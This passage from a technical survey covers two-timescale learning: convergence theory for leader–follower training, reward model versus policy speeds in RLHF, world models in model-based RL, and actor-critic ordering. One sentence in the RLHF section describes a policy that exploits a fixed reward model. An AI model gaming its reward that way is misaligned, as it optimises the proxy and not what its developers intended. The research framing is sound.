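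The two rows have the same condition for the leader and differ only in the follower's own stability. Vidyasagar gives the version for many parameters, where matrices replace the four numbers.

In the previous section's worked example, let θ be the action and φ the slope of the reward model. Then h = φ − 0.5θ and g = 2(1 − θ) − φ, which gives p = −0.5, q = 1, r = −2 and s = −1. Both p and s are negative, and ps − qr is 2.5, so the theorem covers both orders. This agrees with the example, where the action ended at 0.8 under both orders.

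Without the penalty on straying from zero, p is zero. A reward model with any positive slope then always gives a larger action a higher score, so the policy has no best response and the fast-policy order fails the fourth assumption. The fast-reward-model order still passes and converges to 1, the ideal action, so only the fast-policy order depends on the penalty to pass.

The follower's condition is also more likely to fail for a policy than for a reward model. A positive p describes a policy that would exploit the current reward model if nobody retrained it, which is the usual worry about RLHF. A positive s would describe a reward model that moves away from the best fit to a fixed set of labels, which is hard to imagine when it trains by minimising prediction loss. The realistic problem for the reward model is an s of zero, which means the labels don't determine its parameters. The theorem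 favours neither order, but this difference between the two learners is a modest reason to prefer a fast reward model.

### How much separation is enough?

Nobody trains with a ratio that grows forever, so it matters what a fixed ratio can do. Let τ = b/a be the reward model's step size divided by the policy's. With one parameter each and small steps, the pair settles if

$$p + \tau s < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad ps - qr > 0$$

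If p and s are both negative, the first condition holds at every ratio, including equal speeds. If only s is negative, the reward model must be more than p/|s| times as fast as the policy.

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, give an example that shows the threshold well. One player chooses x to minimise f, and the other chooses y to maximise it:

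$$f(x,y) = -x^2 + 5xy - y^2$$

The point (0, 0) is optimal for the x-player when it leads, because the follower's best response, y = 2.5x, leaves the leader with a loss of 5.25x², which is smallest at zero. But if y stayed at zero, the x-player would do better by moving away. Here p = 2 and s = −2, so the threshold is 1. The players settle at (0, 0) if y is faster, circle it forever if the speeds are equal, and spiral outwards if x is faster.

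With many parameters the threshold is harder to find, but it is finite, at least in zero-sum games. Jin and colleagues studied gradient descent–ascent, in which both players take plain gradient steps on the same function in opposite directions. At any fixed ratio, some games have solutions that repel the players, and others have attracting points that are not solutions under either order of play. As the ratio goes to infinity, the attracting points come to match the solutions for a slow leader, with possible exceptions where the follower's Hessian is degenerate (flat in some direction).

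Fiez and Ratliff (2020), in *Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria*, then showed that a finite ratio is enough. Under mild regularity conditions, a rest point is a differential Stackelberg equilibrium if and only if there is a finite τ* such that the point attracts at every ratio above τ*. They also proved that a rest point which attracts at equal speeds but isn't such an equilibrium repels above some finite ratio. They illustrate each result with a game that has two parameters per player, and the threshold in both games is 2.

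That is encouraging, but it doesn't give developers a setting to use. Calculating τ* requires the second derivatives at the equilibrium, which a developer doesn't have before training and would struggle to work with afterwards for a large network. The results also cover only zero-sum games. Fiez and Ratliff expect their method to extend to other games, but in RLHF even a stable rest point of the plain gradients generally won't be a Stackelberg equilibrium.

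A ratio can also be good enough for convergence and still be bad for training. In the worked example without the penalty, p is zero and s is −1, so the learners settle at any fixed ratio. But if the policy is 100 times faster, the action climbs past 14 before it turns back towards 1. (This calculation uses very small steps, unlike the full alternation that diverged in the previous section.)

When the learners move at equal speeds with noisy gradients, the outcome is less predictable. Heusel and colleagues report that theory generally guarantees only that the learners keep returning to a neighbourhood of the solution, which "can be very large". In an earlier network-flow problem they use as an example, the parameters kept returning to a region near the optimum when the gradient errors were small and typically diverged when the errors were large.

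A single timescale is enough under stronger assumptions. Vidyasagar notes that if the two equations are globally stable when run at the same speed, the one-learner theory applies to the pair. He cites actor-critic methods as a case where that stability fails but separating the speeds restores it. *Convergence Rate in Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation with State (Time)-Dependence* (2025) credits Shen and Chen (2022) with showing that the step-size ratio can stay fixed under stricter conditions on the two update functions.

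Work on bilevel problems, where one optimisation is nested inside another, has also relied on updating the two levels at separate speeds. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2020 result by Hong and colleagues that covers an actor-critic algorithm of this kind. The result assumes that a linear critic can represent the true values exactly, which makes the total derivative equal to the plain gradient. A language-model reward model is unlikely to meet such an assumption.

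### What a fast learner costs

Borkar's theorem describes where training converges as the number of steps goes to infinity. Two results from 2026 describe the error after a finite number of steps, and both show that speed has a drawback.

Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026), in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes*, keep both step sizes constant, as practitioners often do. The learners forget their starting points exponentially fast, but they never converge completely. With b for the fast step and a for the slow one, the mean squared error of each learner is eventually at most of order

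$$b + \frac{a^2}{b^2}$$

The first term is noise, which grows with the fast learner's step. The second has the same form as the squared lag from the first section.

The formula suggests how large a gap in speed is useful. The second term falls to the size of the first when a = b^1.5, which makes the fast learner 1/√b times as fast as the slow one. For b = 0.01 the ratio is 10, and for b = 0.0001 it is 100. A wider gap doesn't improve the order of the bound, and it makes the slow learner take longer to converge. These figures ignore problem-dependent constants, so they indicate how the useful ratio changes with the step size but shouldn't be used as settings.

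Lamouri and colleagues prove that the noise term is unavoidable in general, but they leave open whether the lag term is. In their example of a persistent lag, the slow variable keeps moving away from the fast one, which breaks one of their assumptions about the slow learner. In a smoother problem, the lag may well vanish once the slow learner settles, though it would still matter during training, while the policy is moving. The analysis also assumes that the fast learner has a strongly attracting best response and that both learners' parameters stay in a bounded region. But it allows the data distribution to depend on the current parameters, which is helpful for RLHF.

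Sarkar and Aggarwal (2026), in *Nonlinear Two-Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, study shrinking steps. The slow learner's step falls like 1/n and the fast learner's like 1/n^κ, with κ between ½ and 1. In a simplified model of training near a solution, the slow learner's mean squared error is at most of order

$$n^{-1} + n^{-\kappa(1+\rho)}$$

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how smoothly the slow learner's gradient depends on the fast learner's error.

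The second term arises because the fast learner jitters around its best response. Opposite errors average out if they push the slow learner in opposite directions, but leave a bias if they push it the same way. With smooth curvature (ρ = 1), the bias is too small to affect the rate. With kinks (ρ = 0) and κ = 0.6, the worst-case error falls only like n^−0.6, so reducing it tenfold takes about 46 times as many steps instead of 10.

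A matching lower bound shows that the plain update can't avoid this slowdown in the worst case. Sarkar and Aggarwal avoid it by keeping a running estimate of the bias, updated at a speed between those of the two learners, and subtracting it from the slow learner's update. This restores the 1/n rate at every level of smoothness. The correction needs direct access to the biased term, which the simplified model provides but real training generally doesn't.

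In both results, the fast learner's noise reaches the slow learner. A fast reward model passes on noise from its labels, and a fast policy passes on noise from its sampled responses. Labels are usually much scarcer than responses, so noise may be a more serious problem with a fast reward model than with a fast policy. This is a drawback to weigh against the stability argument above.

### Where language-model training breaks the assumptions

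Constant step sizes violate the second assumption because the sum of their squares is infinite. This is probably the least worrying violation. Lamouri and colleagues show that, under their conditions, it leaves a limited error and doesn't by itself prevent the learners from settling nearby.

Adam, a widely used optimiser, is harder to fit into the theory. It divides each parameter's averaged gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's recent size, so the actual step sizes depend on the data as well as the schedule. Heusel and colleagues extend their convergence result to Adam, but they assume that the average squared gradient doesn't change over time and that Adam's averaging constants change along with the step size. These assumptions may not hold in practice, because refreshing the reward model can abruptly change the size of the policy's gradients, and practitioners usually keep the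 averaging constants fixed.

Refreshing the reward model only a few times is a more basic departure from the theorem's assumptions. If the policy takes thousands of steps while the reward model retrains five times, the reward model isn't a slow learner in the theorem's sense, because it stays fixed for long periods and then changes abruptly. The results on repeated retraining in the previous section describe this case better, and under them a large ratio of policy steps to refreshes doesn't guarantee convergence.

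Reusing labels undermines the assumption about noise. If each reward-model update used new comparisons from the current policy, random labelling errors would tend to cancel. When the reward model trains repeatedly on the same comparisons, the same errors push it in the same direction each time. Vidyasagar's theorem allows errors with a nonzero mean, within limits, but a systematic mistake that all labellers share would remain however long training ran.

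The assumption of an attracting best response is the one most likely to fail in an important way, because many reward models can fit the same labels equally well. Some of their differences are harmless, such as a constant added to every score. But two reward models can also agree on every labelled pair and disagree about responses that the policy hasn't written yet, and the policy's next move depends on those scores. A fast reward model then has no single best response, and a slow one also lacks a single point to converge to. Heusel and colleagues suggest weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, to add the missing curvature. That can make the mathematics work by selecting one of the candidates, but it doesn't ensure that the selected model scores new responses correctly.

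The policy is in a better position on paper. Considered as a distribution over responses, its best response to a fixed reward model is unique:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, \exp\!\big(r_\phi(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The optimal policy under a KL penalty also varies smoothly with the reward model's scores, but it can change very steeply. With a penalty coefficient of β = 0.05, raising one response's score by 0.1 multiplies its odds by e², or about 7. A weak KL penalty therefore technically satisfies the smoothness assumption but leaves the policy very sensitive to small changes in the reward model.

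A broader reason for caution, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) write in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, is that theory about the limit of infinite data offers little guidance on how much data a large problem needs, and sharp finite-sample results exist only for relatively basic settings. Training a language model against a changing reward model is more complex than those settings.

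### What survives as a guide

Developers can test the fourth assumption by freezing the learner they intend to be slow, training the other one several times from different starting points, and comparing the results on new responses. If the fast learner doesn't settle, or settles on substantially different behaviour each time, changing the ratio of speeds won't fix the problem.

Developers can also measure the lag of a fast reward model directly. They can collect new comparisons from the current policy, set some aside, refresh the reward model on the rest, and compare its loss on the set-aside comparisons before and after the refresh. A large drop means the reward model had fallen behind, so the policy should slow down or the refreshes should come more often. A small drop is harder to interpret, because it would also occur if the reward model couldn't learn from the new labels.

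Passing these checks does not show that the final policy is good, because training can converge to a policy whose true quality is low. With the stronger penalty of β = 4, the worked example meets the theorem's conditions on the rest points under both orders, but training ends far from the ideal action.

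## In model-based reinforcement learning, should the policy or the learned model change slowly?

Training can work with either the policy or the learned model changing slowly. Rajeswaran and colleagues tested both options on simulated robots and found that training was stable and efficient when one learner changed slowly and the other quickly. Training was somewhat faster when the policy was the slow learner. But the two versions also differed in other ways, and later experiments suggest that the choice of training data may explain much of the gap.

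Model-based reinforcement learning trains a policy inside a learned simulator. The simulator, called a world model, predicts the environment's next state from the current state and the policy's action. The policy first acts in the real environment for a few episodes, and the world model learns from those episodes. The policy then practises inside the world model, where generating experience takes only computation.

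With θ for the policy's parameters and φ now for the world model's, the two objectives are

$$J(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta \text{ in the world model}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t)\Big], \qquad L(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta \text{ in reality}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot|s,a)\,\|\,P_\phi(\cdot|s,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here r(s_t) is the reward in the state at time t, and the discount factor γ, just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. P gives the true probabilities of the next state, and P_φ gives the world model's predictions of them. The policy maximises J and the world model minimises L. Rajeswaran and colleagues treat the reward function as known, so the world model only has to learn how the environment behaves.

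A world model that was accurate in every state would end the interdependence between policy and model, because any policy that did well in the model would also do well in reality. But training it would require data from every state. A self-driving car, in their example, would have to learn all the different ways it can tumble and crash. In practice, the world model learns about the states the policy visits and may be badly wrong about the rest.

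### What an equilibrium guarantees

Suppose training has reached a point where neither learner can improve much alone. The world model's error on the policy's own data is at most ε_m at every time step, and no other policy would beat the current one inside the world model by more than ε_π. Rajeswaran and colleagues prove a limit on how far this policy can fall short of the best possible policy θ*:

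$$J_{\text{real}}(\theta^*) - J_{\text{real}}(\theta) \;\le\; \epsilon_\pi + \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\epsilon_m} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\mu^{\theta^*}_{\text{real}},\, \mu^{\theta^*}_{\phi}\big)$$

J_real is the return in the real environment, and R_max is the largest reward in one step. The two μ's are the distributions of states and actions that the best policy would produce in the real environment and in the world model. D_TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

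The proof adds and subtracts the returns that both policies would earn inside the world model, which splits the shortfall into three gaps:

$$\big[J(\theta^*,\phi) - J(\theta,\phi)\big] + \big[J(\theta,\phi) - J_{\text{real}}(\theta)\big] + \big[J_{\text{real}}(\theta^*) - J(\theta^*,\phi)\big]$$

The gap in the first bracket comes from imperfect planning, and more computation shrinks it. The middle bracket measures how much the current policy's predicted return under the world model exceeds its real return, and more data and a larger network shrink it. The bound on this bracket contains (1 − γ)² because prediction errors compound. An average error of ε per step can shift the distribution of simulated states by up to εt after t steps.

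The last bracket measures how much the world model underrates the best policy, which may visit states that the current policy never reaches. Suppose a robot arm always reaches around an obstacle on the left. The right-hand route would be quicker, but the world model wrongly predicts that the arm would jam there. The model can fit all its data perfectly and the policy can be optimal inside the model, so training settles at an equilibrium with the arm still going left. The first two error terms are then zero, and the third accounts for the whole loss. This kind of undue pessimism can persist whichever learner changes slowly, whereas if the model had been too optimistic about the right-hand route, the policy would have tried it and collected the data that corrects the mistake.

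Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest starting episodes from a wide range of states, so that the world model's training data covers more of the environment. They also note that a game can have several equilibria and that the third term distinguishes the good ones from the bad.

The theorem is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a numerical guarantee. With γ = 0.995, as in the paper's experiments, the middle term alone exceeds the largest possible return unless ε_m is below about 0.000006.

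They add that a solution to the game with either leader inherits the guarantee. This is a little loose when the policy leads, because the theorem compares policies inside one fixed world model, whereas a true leader compares each policy inside the model that would be refitted to it. A true leader could do better. If every refitted model estimated its own policy's return to within e, the leader's choice would fall short of the best policy by at most ε_π + 2e, with no third term. But the leader would need to know how the model would change when refitted to policies that haven't been tried. Rajeswaran and colleagues use the first-order shortcut, so their algorithm can still stop with the arm on the left.

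### Four ways to train the pair

In the simplest algorithm, the policy takes one gradient step inside the current world model while the model takes one on the current policy's data, and neither uses the other's new parameters. Small steps by both learners waste data, because the policy could take many steps inside an updated model before the model needed more data.

Simultaneous best responses are the other extreme, in which the policy trains nearly to convergence in the old world model while the model trains nearly to convergence on the old policy's data. Each learner is then well adapted to an outdated version of the other. The new policy visits states that were not in the new model's training data, and the next round starts from that mismatch.

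The other two algorithms put the learners in order. Policy as Leader refits the world model thoroughly on recent data and then moves the policy a little:

$$\phi_{k+1} \approx \arg\min_\phi L(\theta_k,\phi), \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \alpha\,\nabla_\theta J(\theta_k,\phi_{k+1})$$

Model as Leader optimises the policy thoroughly inside the current world model, collects data with the new policy, and then moves the model a little:

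$$\theta_{k+1} \approx \arg\max_\theta J(\theta,\phi_k), \qquad \phi_{k+1} = \phi_k - \beta\,\nabla_\phi L(\theta_{k+1},\phi_k)$$

In practice, the model is trained with a few passes over all the data collected so far, rather than a single small step. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total, so the model changes less each round.

Their settings differed as follows:

| Setting | Policy as Leader | Model as Leader |
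|---|---|---|
| New data per round, most robot tasks | 5 episodes | 20 episodes |
| Policy steps per round | 4 | 25 |
| Data for refitting the world model | latest 2,500 samples | everything so far |
| Passes over that data | 100 | 10 |

These numbers make the labels "fast" and "slow" less clear-cut. Per episode of real experience, the policy takes 0.8 steps under Policy as Leader and 1.25 under Model as Leader, which isn't a large difference. Once the pool holds 25,000 samples, one refit takes 1,250 gradient steps under both orders, with batches of 200. The orders differ most in how far the policy moves between refits and how old the model's data are. The model in Model as Leader is slow mainly because it is trained on so much past data.

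Both versions trained an ensemble of four world models. When several models fit the data equally well, the usual definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium has the leader optimize for the one that is worst for it. When the policy leads, Rajeswaran and colleagues treat an ensemble as a finite sample of those models. But their policy update pools simulated episodes from all four models, so it improves the policy's average performance across the ensemble instead of its worst case.

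### What happened on the robot tasks

They ran all four algorithms on four simulated tasks: a three-fingered claw turning a tap, a four-legged robot turning to face a given direction, a seven-jointed arm reaching for points in space, and a 24-jointed hand turning a pen. Each used five random seeds.

Simultaneous gradient steps eventually reached a success rate near 100%, but slowly and with large fluctuations. Simultaneous best responses never made consistent progress. Both leader–follower versions improved almost steadily and learned every task efficiently. Policy as Leader needed less data than Model as Leader.

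They also ran the two leader–follower versions on three standard OpenAI Gym benchmarks: balancing a pendulum, a one-legged hopper and a four-legged "ant". Policy as Leader was about twice as data-efficient as MBPO, a leading method at the time, on the pendulum and the hopper. The MBPO results came from earlier published work, so implementation differences could account for some of that advantage.

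The clearest result is that simultaneous best responses fail, which matches the earlier worked example. The advantage of Policy as Leader over Model as Leader is less certain. The settings came from a search on the claw task and were reused elsewhere with minor changes, so a different search could have narrowed or widened the gap.

Further measurements on the claw task compared the tap's predicted angle with its real angle over whole simulated trajectories. Policy as Leader had the more accurate world model early in training, but Model as Leader had overtaken it by the end, probably because its pool contained data from very different policies. The early lead in accuracy may be part of why Policy as Leader learned faster.

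### What if the world or the goal changes?

Rajeswaran and colleagues then ran two tests, on the arm task only, in which they changed the task partway through training. In one, they changed the length of the forearm after 10,000 samples, so the same commands now moved the arm differently. In the other, they moved the targets to a different region after 8,000 samples. Performance dropped at each change. Policy as Leader recovered faster after the forearm changed, and Model as Leader recovered faster after the targets moved.

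The data each model keeps explains the forearm result. With a limit of 2,500 samples, Policy as Leader has discarded every measurement of the old arm after 2,500 new ones, whereas Model as Leader keeps all its data. After another 10,000 samples, half or more of that data still describes the old arm, so the policy trains on a model that compromises between the old arm and the new one.

When the targets move, old data remain correct. The known reward function gives the right reward for the new targets, so the policy can start training on them at once if the world model is accurate in that region. Model as Leader has a broader pool of experience than Policy as Leader, and it gives the policy 25 steps before the next round of data collection instead of 4.

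The test doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages. Running it with small policy steps and a large data pool would show whether broad data is enough, while many policy steps and a small pool would show whether a fast policy is enough. Rajeswaran and colleagues recommend Policy as Leader when the dynamics drift and Model as Leader when tasks change. The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence comes from one simulated arm, with one change in dynamics and one change in task.

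Later work on memory gives some reason to think that speed matters less than which old data is discarded. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) also traces slow adaptation to stale data, in this case after the reward function changes in one part of the environment. The method deletes old samples only if they lie close to newly observed ones, so the world model can adapt where something has changed and stay accurate elsewhere. It worked with a deep version of Dyna, a classic method that mixes real and simulated experience, and with the more recent PlaNet and DreamerV2. A world model with a long memory can therefore recover from a local change if the outdated samples are deleted. A longer forearm affects every movement of the arm, however, so deleting only samples near the new ones would probably help less with that change.

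### Recent data or all of it?

Old data can make a world model less accurate for the current policy even if the environment doesn't change. A model fitted to one policy becomes less reliable as that policy changes, and *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) derives a bound on the error this causes in the policy's gradient. In *Live in the Moment* (2022), Wang, Wongkamjan and colleagues measured the problem in MBPO, which trains its world model on data from all past policies with equal weight. The model predicted past policies' experience well on average but was noticeably less accurate on the current policy's.

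Taking the model and data from several points in a run and training to convergence barely reduced the error on newly generated data. A larger learning rate or more steps per round therefore wouldn't have helped much. This is a fairly clean example of a learner that is behind because of its data.

Their remedy keeps all the data but gives more weight to past policies that behave like the current one. They didn't train on the newest policy's data alone, because each policy supplies too few samples to learn accurate dynamics from. They also tried a simpler rule in which weights decay with age, at four different rates. Final returns on three simulated walking robots were:

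| Task | Equal weights | Best age-based rule | Weights by similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,126 | 3,383 | 3,641 |
| Walker2d | 4,366 | 4,643 | 5,304 |
| Humanoid | 4,148 | 5,198 | 5,885 |

Favouring recent data helped on every task, and favouring data from policies similar to the current one helped more. Wang and colleagues changed only how the world model was trained, so this is better evidence for keeping the model close to the current policy than the comparison of Policy as Leader with Model as Leader, where several settings changed together. However, they caution that a model specialised to the current policy may generalise less well, which could matter on tasks that need a lot of exploration. The same trade-off appears in the moved-targets test and as the third term of the equilibrium theorem.

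### The case for limiting changes to the model

Other researchers have concentrated on the damage that an abrupt change in the world model can do. Ji, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *When to Update Your Model*, analyse a policy that trains almost to optimality inside each successive model, as in Model as Leader. Going from model 1 to model 2, they prove that the change in true return is at least

$$\kappa\,(e_1 - e_2) + (C_2 - C_1) - \epsilon_{\text{opt}}$$

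where e is each model's prediction error on its own policy's real experience and C is the highest return that any policy could achieve inside that model. The constant κ depends on the discount factor and the size of the rewards, and ε_opt allows for imperfect policy training. A more accurate model raises the first term. But a large change can lower C by more than the gain in accuracy, and then the guarantee of improvement is gone.

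Performance may not fall when the guarantee is lost. C may drop only because the old model was too optimistic, in which case the drop is a correction. Still, the bound is a reason to check the size of each model update as well as its accuracy.

Ji and colleagues turn this into a rule for when to retrain the world model. Their algorithm estimates how much the model would shift, using the range of states in the data and the current model's error on the new samples, and uses that estimate instead of a fixed schedule to decide when to retrain. In a simplified case that they solve exactly, the gaps between updates should grow as the model improves, because a better model needs more new data to improve further. This suggests that no single ratio of speeds is best for a whole run. In their experiments, the method learned much faster than other leading model-based methods. The follow-up *How to Fine-tune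 the Model* (2023) replaces the fixed limit on model change with one that adapts during training.

A more direct test of abrupt updates comes from Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *CoMoU*. They start with a world model and policy trained on a fixed dataset, then continue training both in the live environment. The new experience can look quite unlike the old dataset, and an unrestricted refit can change the model drastically. Their method blends the old predictions with the new data:

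$$P_{\text{new}} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda+1}\,P_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{\lambda+1}\,P_{\text{data}}$$

With λ = 9, for example, each update moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards the data. On the Walker2d robot, performance collapsed at times with unrestricted updates but not with restricted ones, though the averages cover only three seeds. The restricted model provably still converges to the true dynamics if the observed frequencies do, so the restriction slows learning without reducing eventual accuracy.

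The success of Policy as Leader, which refits its model as thoroughly as possible, is consistent with this because thorough training doesn't necessarily change the model much. If the policy has taken only four small steps since the last refit, the new data resemble the old data, and the best-fitting model changes only slightly. A thorough refit is dangerous when the data have changed a lot. Simultaneous best responses cause such a large change every round, and moving from a fixed dataset to live experience causes one at the start.

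### Changing the learning rates directly

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to isolating the effect of learning speed. They train from a fixed dataset, with the policy as leader and the world model as follower. However, they train the world model to minimize the policy's return, rather than only to predict accurately. The model must stay within a set distance of the best fit to the data, so that the policy learns to cope with the worst plausible environment.

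One experiment varied the learning rates of the policy and the world model on a single task, a hopping robot with 5% noise in its movements. Scores run from about 0 for a random policy to about 100 for an expert. When the policy's rate was at least as high as the world model's, the score fell to about 3.3. Performance was consistently high only when the world model's rate was much higher, as with 0.01 for the model and 0.0001 for the policy.

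A high policy rate could also have caused the collapse by itself, whatever the world model's rate. One failing pair had both rates at 0.01, a hundred times the policy rate in the successful pair with the same model rate. The result also supports a fast follower only in a method designed to have one. Making the policy faster in this algorithm does not turn it into Model as Leader, because the policy still uses the leader's update and the world model still uses the follower's.

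On a different task, with a walking robot, they kept the policy as leader and varied how much of the world model's response the policy's gradient included. Return was lowest when the gradient left the response out, and only marginally higher with the ordinary total derivative. It rose much more when the gradient also accounted for changes in how strongly training enforces the limit on the world model's distance from the data. A plain predictor has no such limit, so that gain may not carry over to Policy as Leader as Rajeswaran and colleagues define it.

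## Must a critic learn faster than its actor?

Actor-critic methods train a policy, the actor, alongside a critic, which estimates how much reward the policy will collect in the future. The critic usually learns faster. Training also converges when the actor learns faster, both in theory and in small tests. With neural networks, though, the critic is generally easier than the actor to keep near its best response, so a faster critic is the safer default.

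A world model predicts the next state, while a critic predicts the total reward from a state onwards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

The value of a state depends on who acts from there. A chess position can be winning for a grandmaster and lost for a beginner. The critic's target therefore moves whenever the actor changes, even if the rewards stay the same. The critic's estimates in turn determine which actions the actor becomes more likely to take. The actor could instead learn from the rewards it collects, but these vary a lot from one attempt to the next.

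### Policy iteration and value iteration

Two classic methods find the best policy when the rewards and the environment's behaviour are known. Policy iteration works out the exact value of the current policy in every state, switches to whichever actions look best under those values, and repeats. Value iteration doesn't finish evaluating any policy. It just updates each state's value as if the best-looking action would follow:

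$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

Suppose there is one state and two actions, one with a reward of 1 per step and the other with a reward of 2, and γ = 0.9. Always taking the worse action has a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Starting from that policy, policy iteration computes a value of 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 for the worse action and 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 for the better one. It switches to the better action, evaluates the new policy at 20, and stops. Value iteration from the same starting value also picks the better action immediately, but its estimate rises to 11, then 11.9, then 12.71, and needs 22 updates to come within 1 of the true value of 20.

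An actor-critic method with a fast critic behaves like policy iteration, because the critic nearly finishes evaluating the current policy before the actor changes it much. Bhatnagar and colleagues observed that swapping the speeds makes the method behave like value iteration instead, and they named the resulting method critic-actor.

Their version stores a value V(s) for each state and a preference θ(s, a) for each action in each state. The policy picks actions with probability proportional to exp(θ(s, a)). Written for rewards instead of the costs they use, the updates are

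$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha_{\text{critic}}\,\delta, \qquad \theta(s,a) \leftarrow \theta(s,a) + \alpha_{\text{actor}}\,\delta, \qquad \delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

The temporal-difference error δ measures how much better one step turned out than V(s) predicted. The critic computes δ for an action drawn from the current policy, and the actor computes it for the action whose preference it is adjusting. These two rules are the same whether the actor or the critic learns faster, and the only difference is which step size shrinks faster.

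If the actor is fast, V barely changes while the preferences adjust. In Bhatnagar and colleagues' proof, the actor then takes the best-looking action almost every time, so the critic's average update is close to

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha_{\text{critic}}\Big(\max_a \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\big] - V(s)\Big)$$

Each update of the slow critic is a small step of value iteration. A full step multiplies the largest error across states by at most γ, whatever the starting values. The slow critic therefore approaches the optimal values, although it may be far from the current policy's values on the way.

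The proof has two conditions that matter beyond the tabular case. First, training must keep updating every state and action so that no wrong value goes uncorrected. Second, the preferences must stay between fixed limits. Otherwise they could grow forever, and the fast actor would have no best response to settle at, like the policy without a penalty in the earlier worked example. The limits make the final policy slightly worse than optimal, by an amount that shrinks as they widen.

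### Rough parity in small tests

Bhatnagar and colleagues compared the two orders on grid worlds with 400, 1,000 and 10,000 states, where an agent moves between neighbouring cells. Each run lasted 100 million steps, and they averaged over five seeds. Average rewards differed by less than 1% in every tabular test, and computing times were similar. The critic's distance from the optimal values sometimes differed a lot:

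| States | Exponent of critic's step: actor-critic | Exponent of critic's step: critic-actor | Value error: actor-critic | Value error: critic-actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 1 | 79.3 | 17.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 41.3 | 41.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 80.9 | 21.9 |
| 400 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 24.8 | 23.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 370.1 | 155.5 |

A larger exponent means the critic's steps shrink faster. The errors were nearly equal whenever the critic had the same schedule under both orders. Critic-actor had the lower error only where its critic took smaller steps late in training, which probably averaged out more noise. So the large gaps seem to come from the critic's step size, and they are weak evidence about whether it should be faster or slower than the actor. Bhatnagar and colleagues found neither order clearly better, which seems right.

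Bhatnagar and colleagues also describe a traditional argument for a fast critic. If the policy barely moves, estimating its value is essentially a linear problem, which simple linear methods handle well. A fast actor introduces a maximum over actions, which makes the problem nonlinear and can disrupt those methods. They think this advantage has mostly gone, because critics are now usually neural networks, which are nonlinear whichever learner is faster.

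*Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2025) proves convergence both when the critic learns faster and when the actor does, in another tabular setting where an agent tries to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost.

### Does the reversed order need less data?

Panda and Bhatnagar (2024), in *Two-Timescale Critic-Actor for Average Reward MDPs with Function Approximation*, replaced the table of values with a linear critic, which computes a state's value as a weighted sum of its features. They proved that the critic's mean squared error falls below ε after roughly ε^−(2+δ) samples, where δ (here not the temporal-difference error) can be arbitrarily close to zero. An earlier bound for ordinary two-speed actor-critic was ε^−2.5. Under that bound, cutting the error tenfold takes about 316 times as many samples, compared with little more than 100 for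 critic-actor.

δ is small only if the actor and critic learn at almost the same speed, so this is less of an advantage for a fast actor than it looks. If the actor's step size falls like n^−0.5, the best choice in the analysis, and the critic's falls like n^−σ, then the bound on the error falls like n^−(1.5−2σ), ignoring logarithms. By this bound, reaching an error of ε takes about ε^−2.08 samples when σ = 0.51 and about ε^−3.3 when σ = 0.6, which is worse than the bound for ordinary actor-critic.

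The experiments used exponents of 0.50 for the actor and 0.51 for the critic, which makes the actor at most 10% faster over 10,000 steps. The ordinary actor-critic used 0.6 for the actor and 0.4 for the critic, which makes its critic about six times as fast as its actor by the end. Critic-actor earned the highest average reward on all three benchmark tasks, by what Panda and Bhatnagar call small margins, but the experiment was closer to a test of equal speeds than of a fast actor. When they swapped the rates in PPO, the usual order scored slightly higher on all three tasks, though the differences were well within the error ranges on two of them.

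Critic-actor also took about half as long to train on two of the tasks. Learning to balance a pendulum, for example, took 13 seconds instead of 27. The learning rates are unlikely to explain this, since both methods ran for the same number of steps with networks of the same size, and the same swap in PPO changed training time by less than 3%. An implementation difference seems more likely.

*Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms* (Panda and Bhatnagar, 2025) removes the extra δ. Both learners' step sizes now shrink at the same basic rate, except that the actor's is multiplied by √log n. The ratio of the actor's speed to the critic's still grows without limit, as Borkar's theorem requires, but after a million steps this factor is only about 3.7. The sample requirement becomes ε^−2, up to logarithms, matching the best results for learners at a single speed. The paper also weakens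 an assumption in the 2024 proof that softmax policies violate. These are a standard type of policy that includes the exponential form above.

The best rate requires an exponent of exactly 0.5, but the usual conditions for guaranteeing convergence require one above 0.5, so no single exponent provides both. The new version had the best average reward on three further tasks with neural networks, but the differences were again small. On a simulated swimmer, for instance, it scored −0.002 with a standard error of 0.019, and ordinary actor-critic scored −0.011 with a standard error of 0.008.

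These bounds favour keeping the speeds close together, and they don't show that the actor should be the faster learner.

### Which follower is easier to keep up to date?

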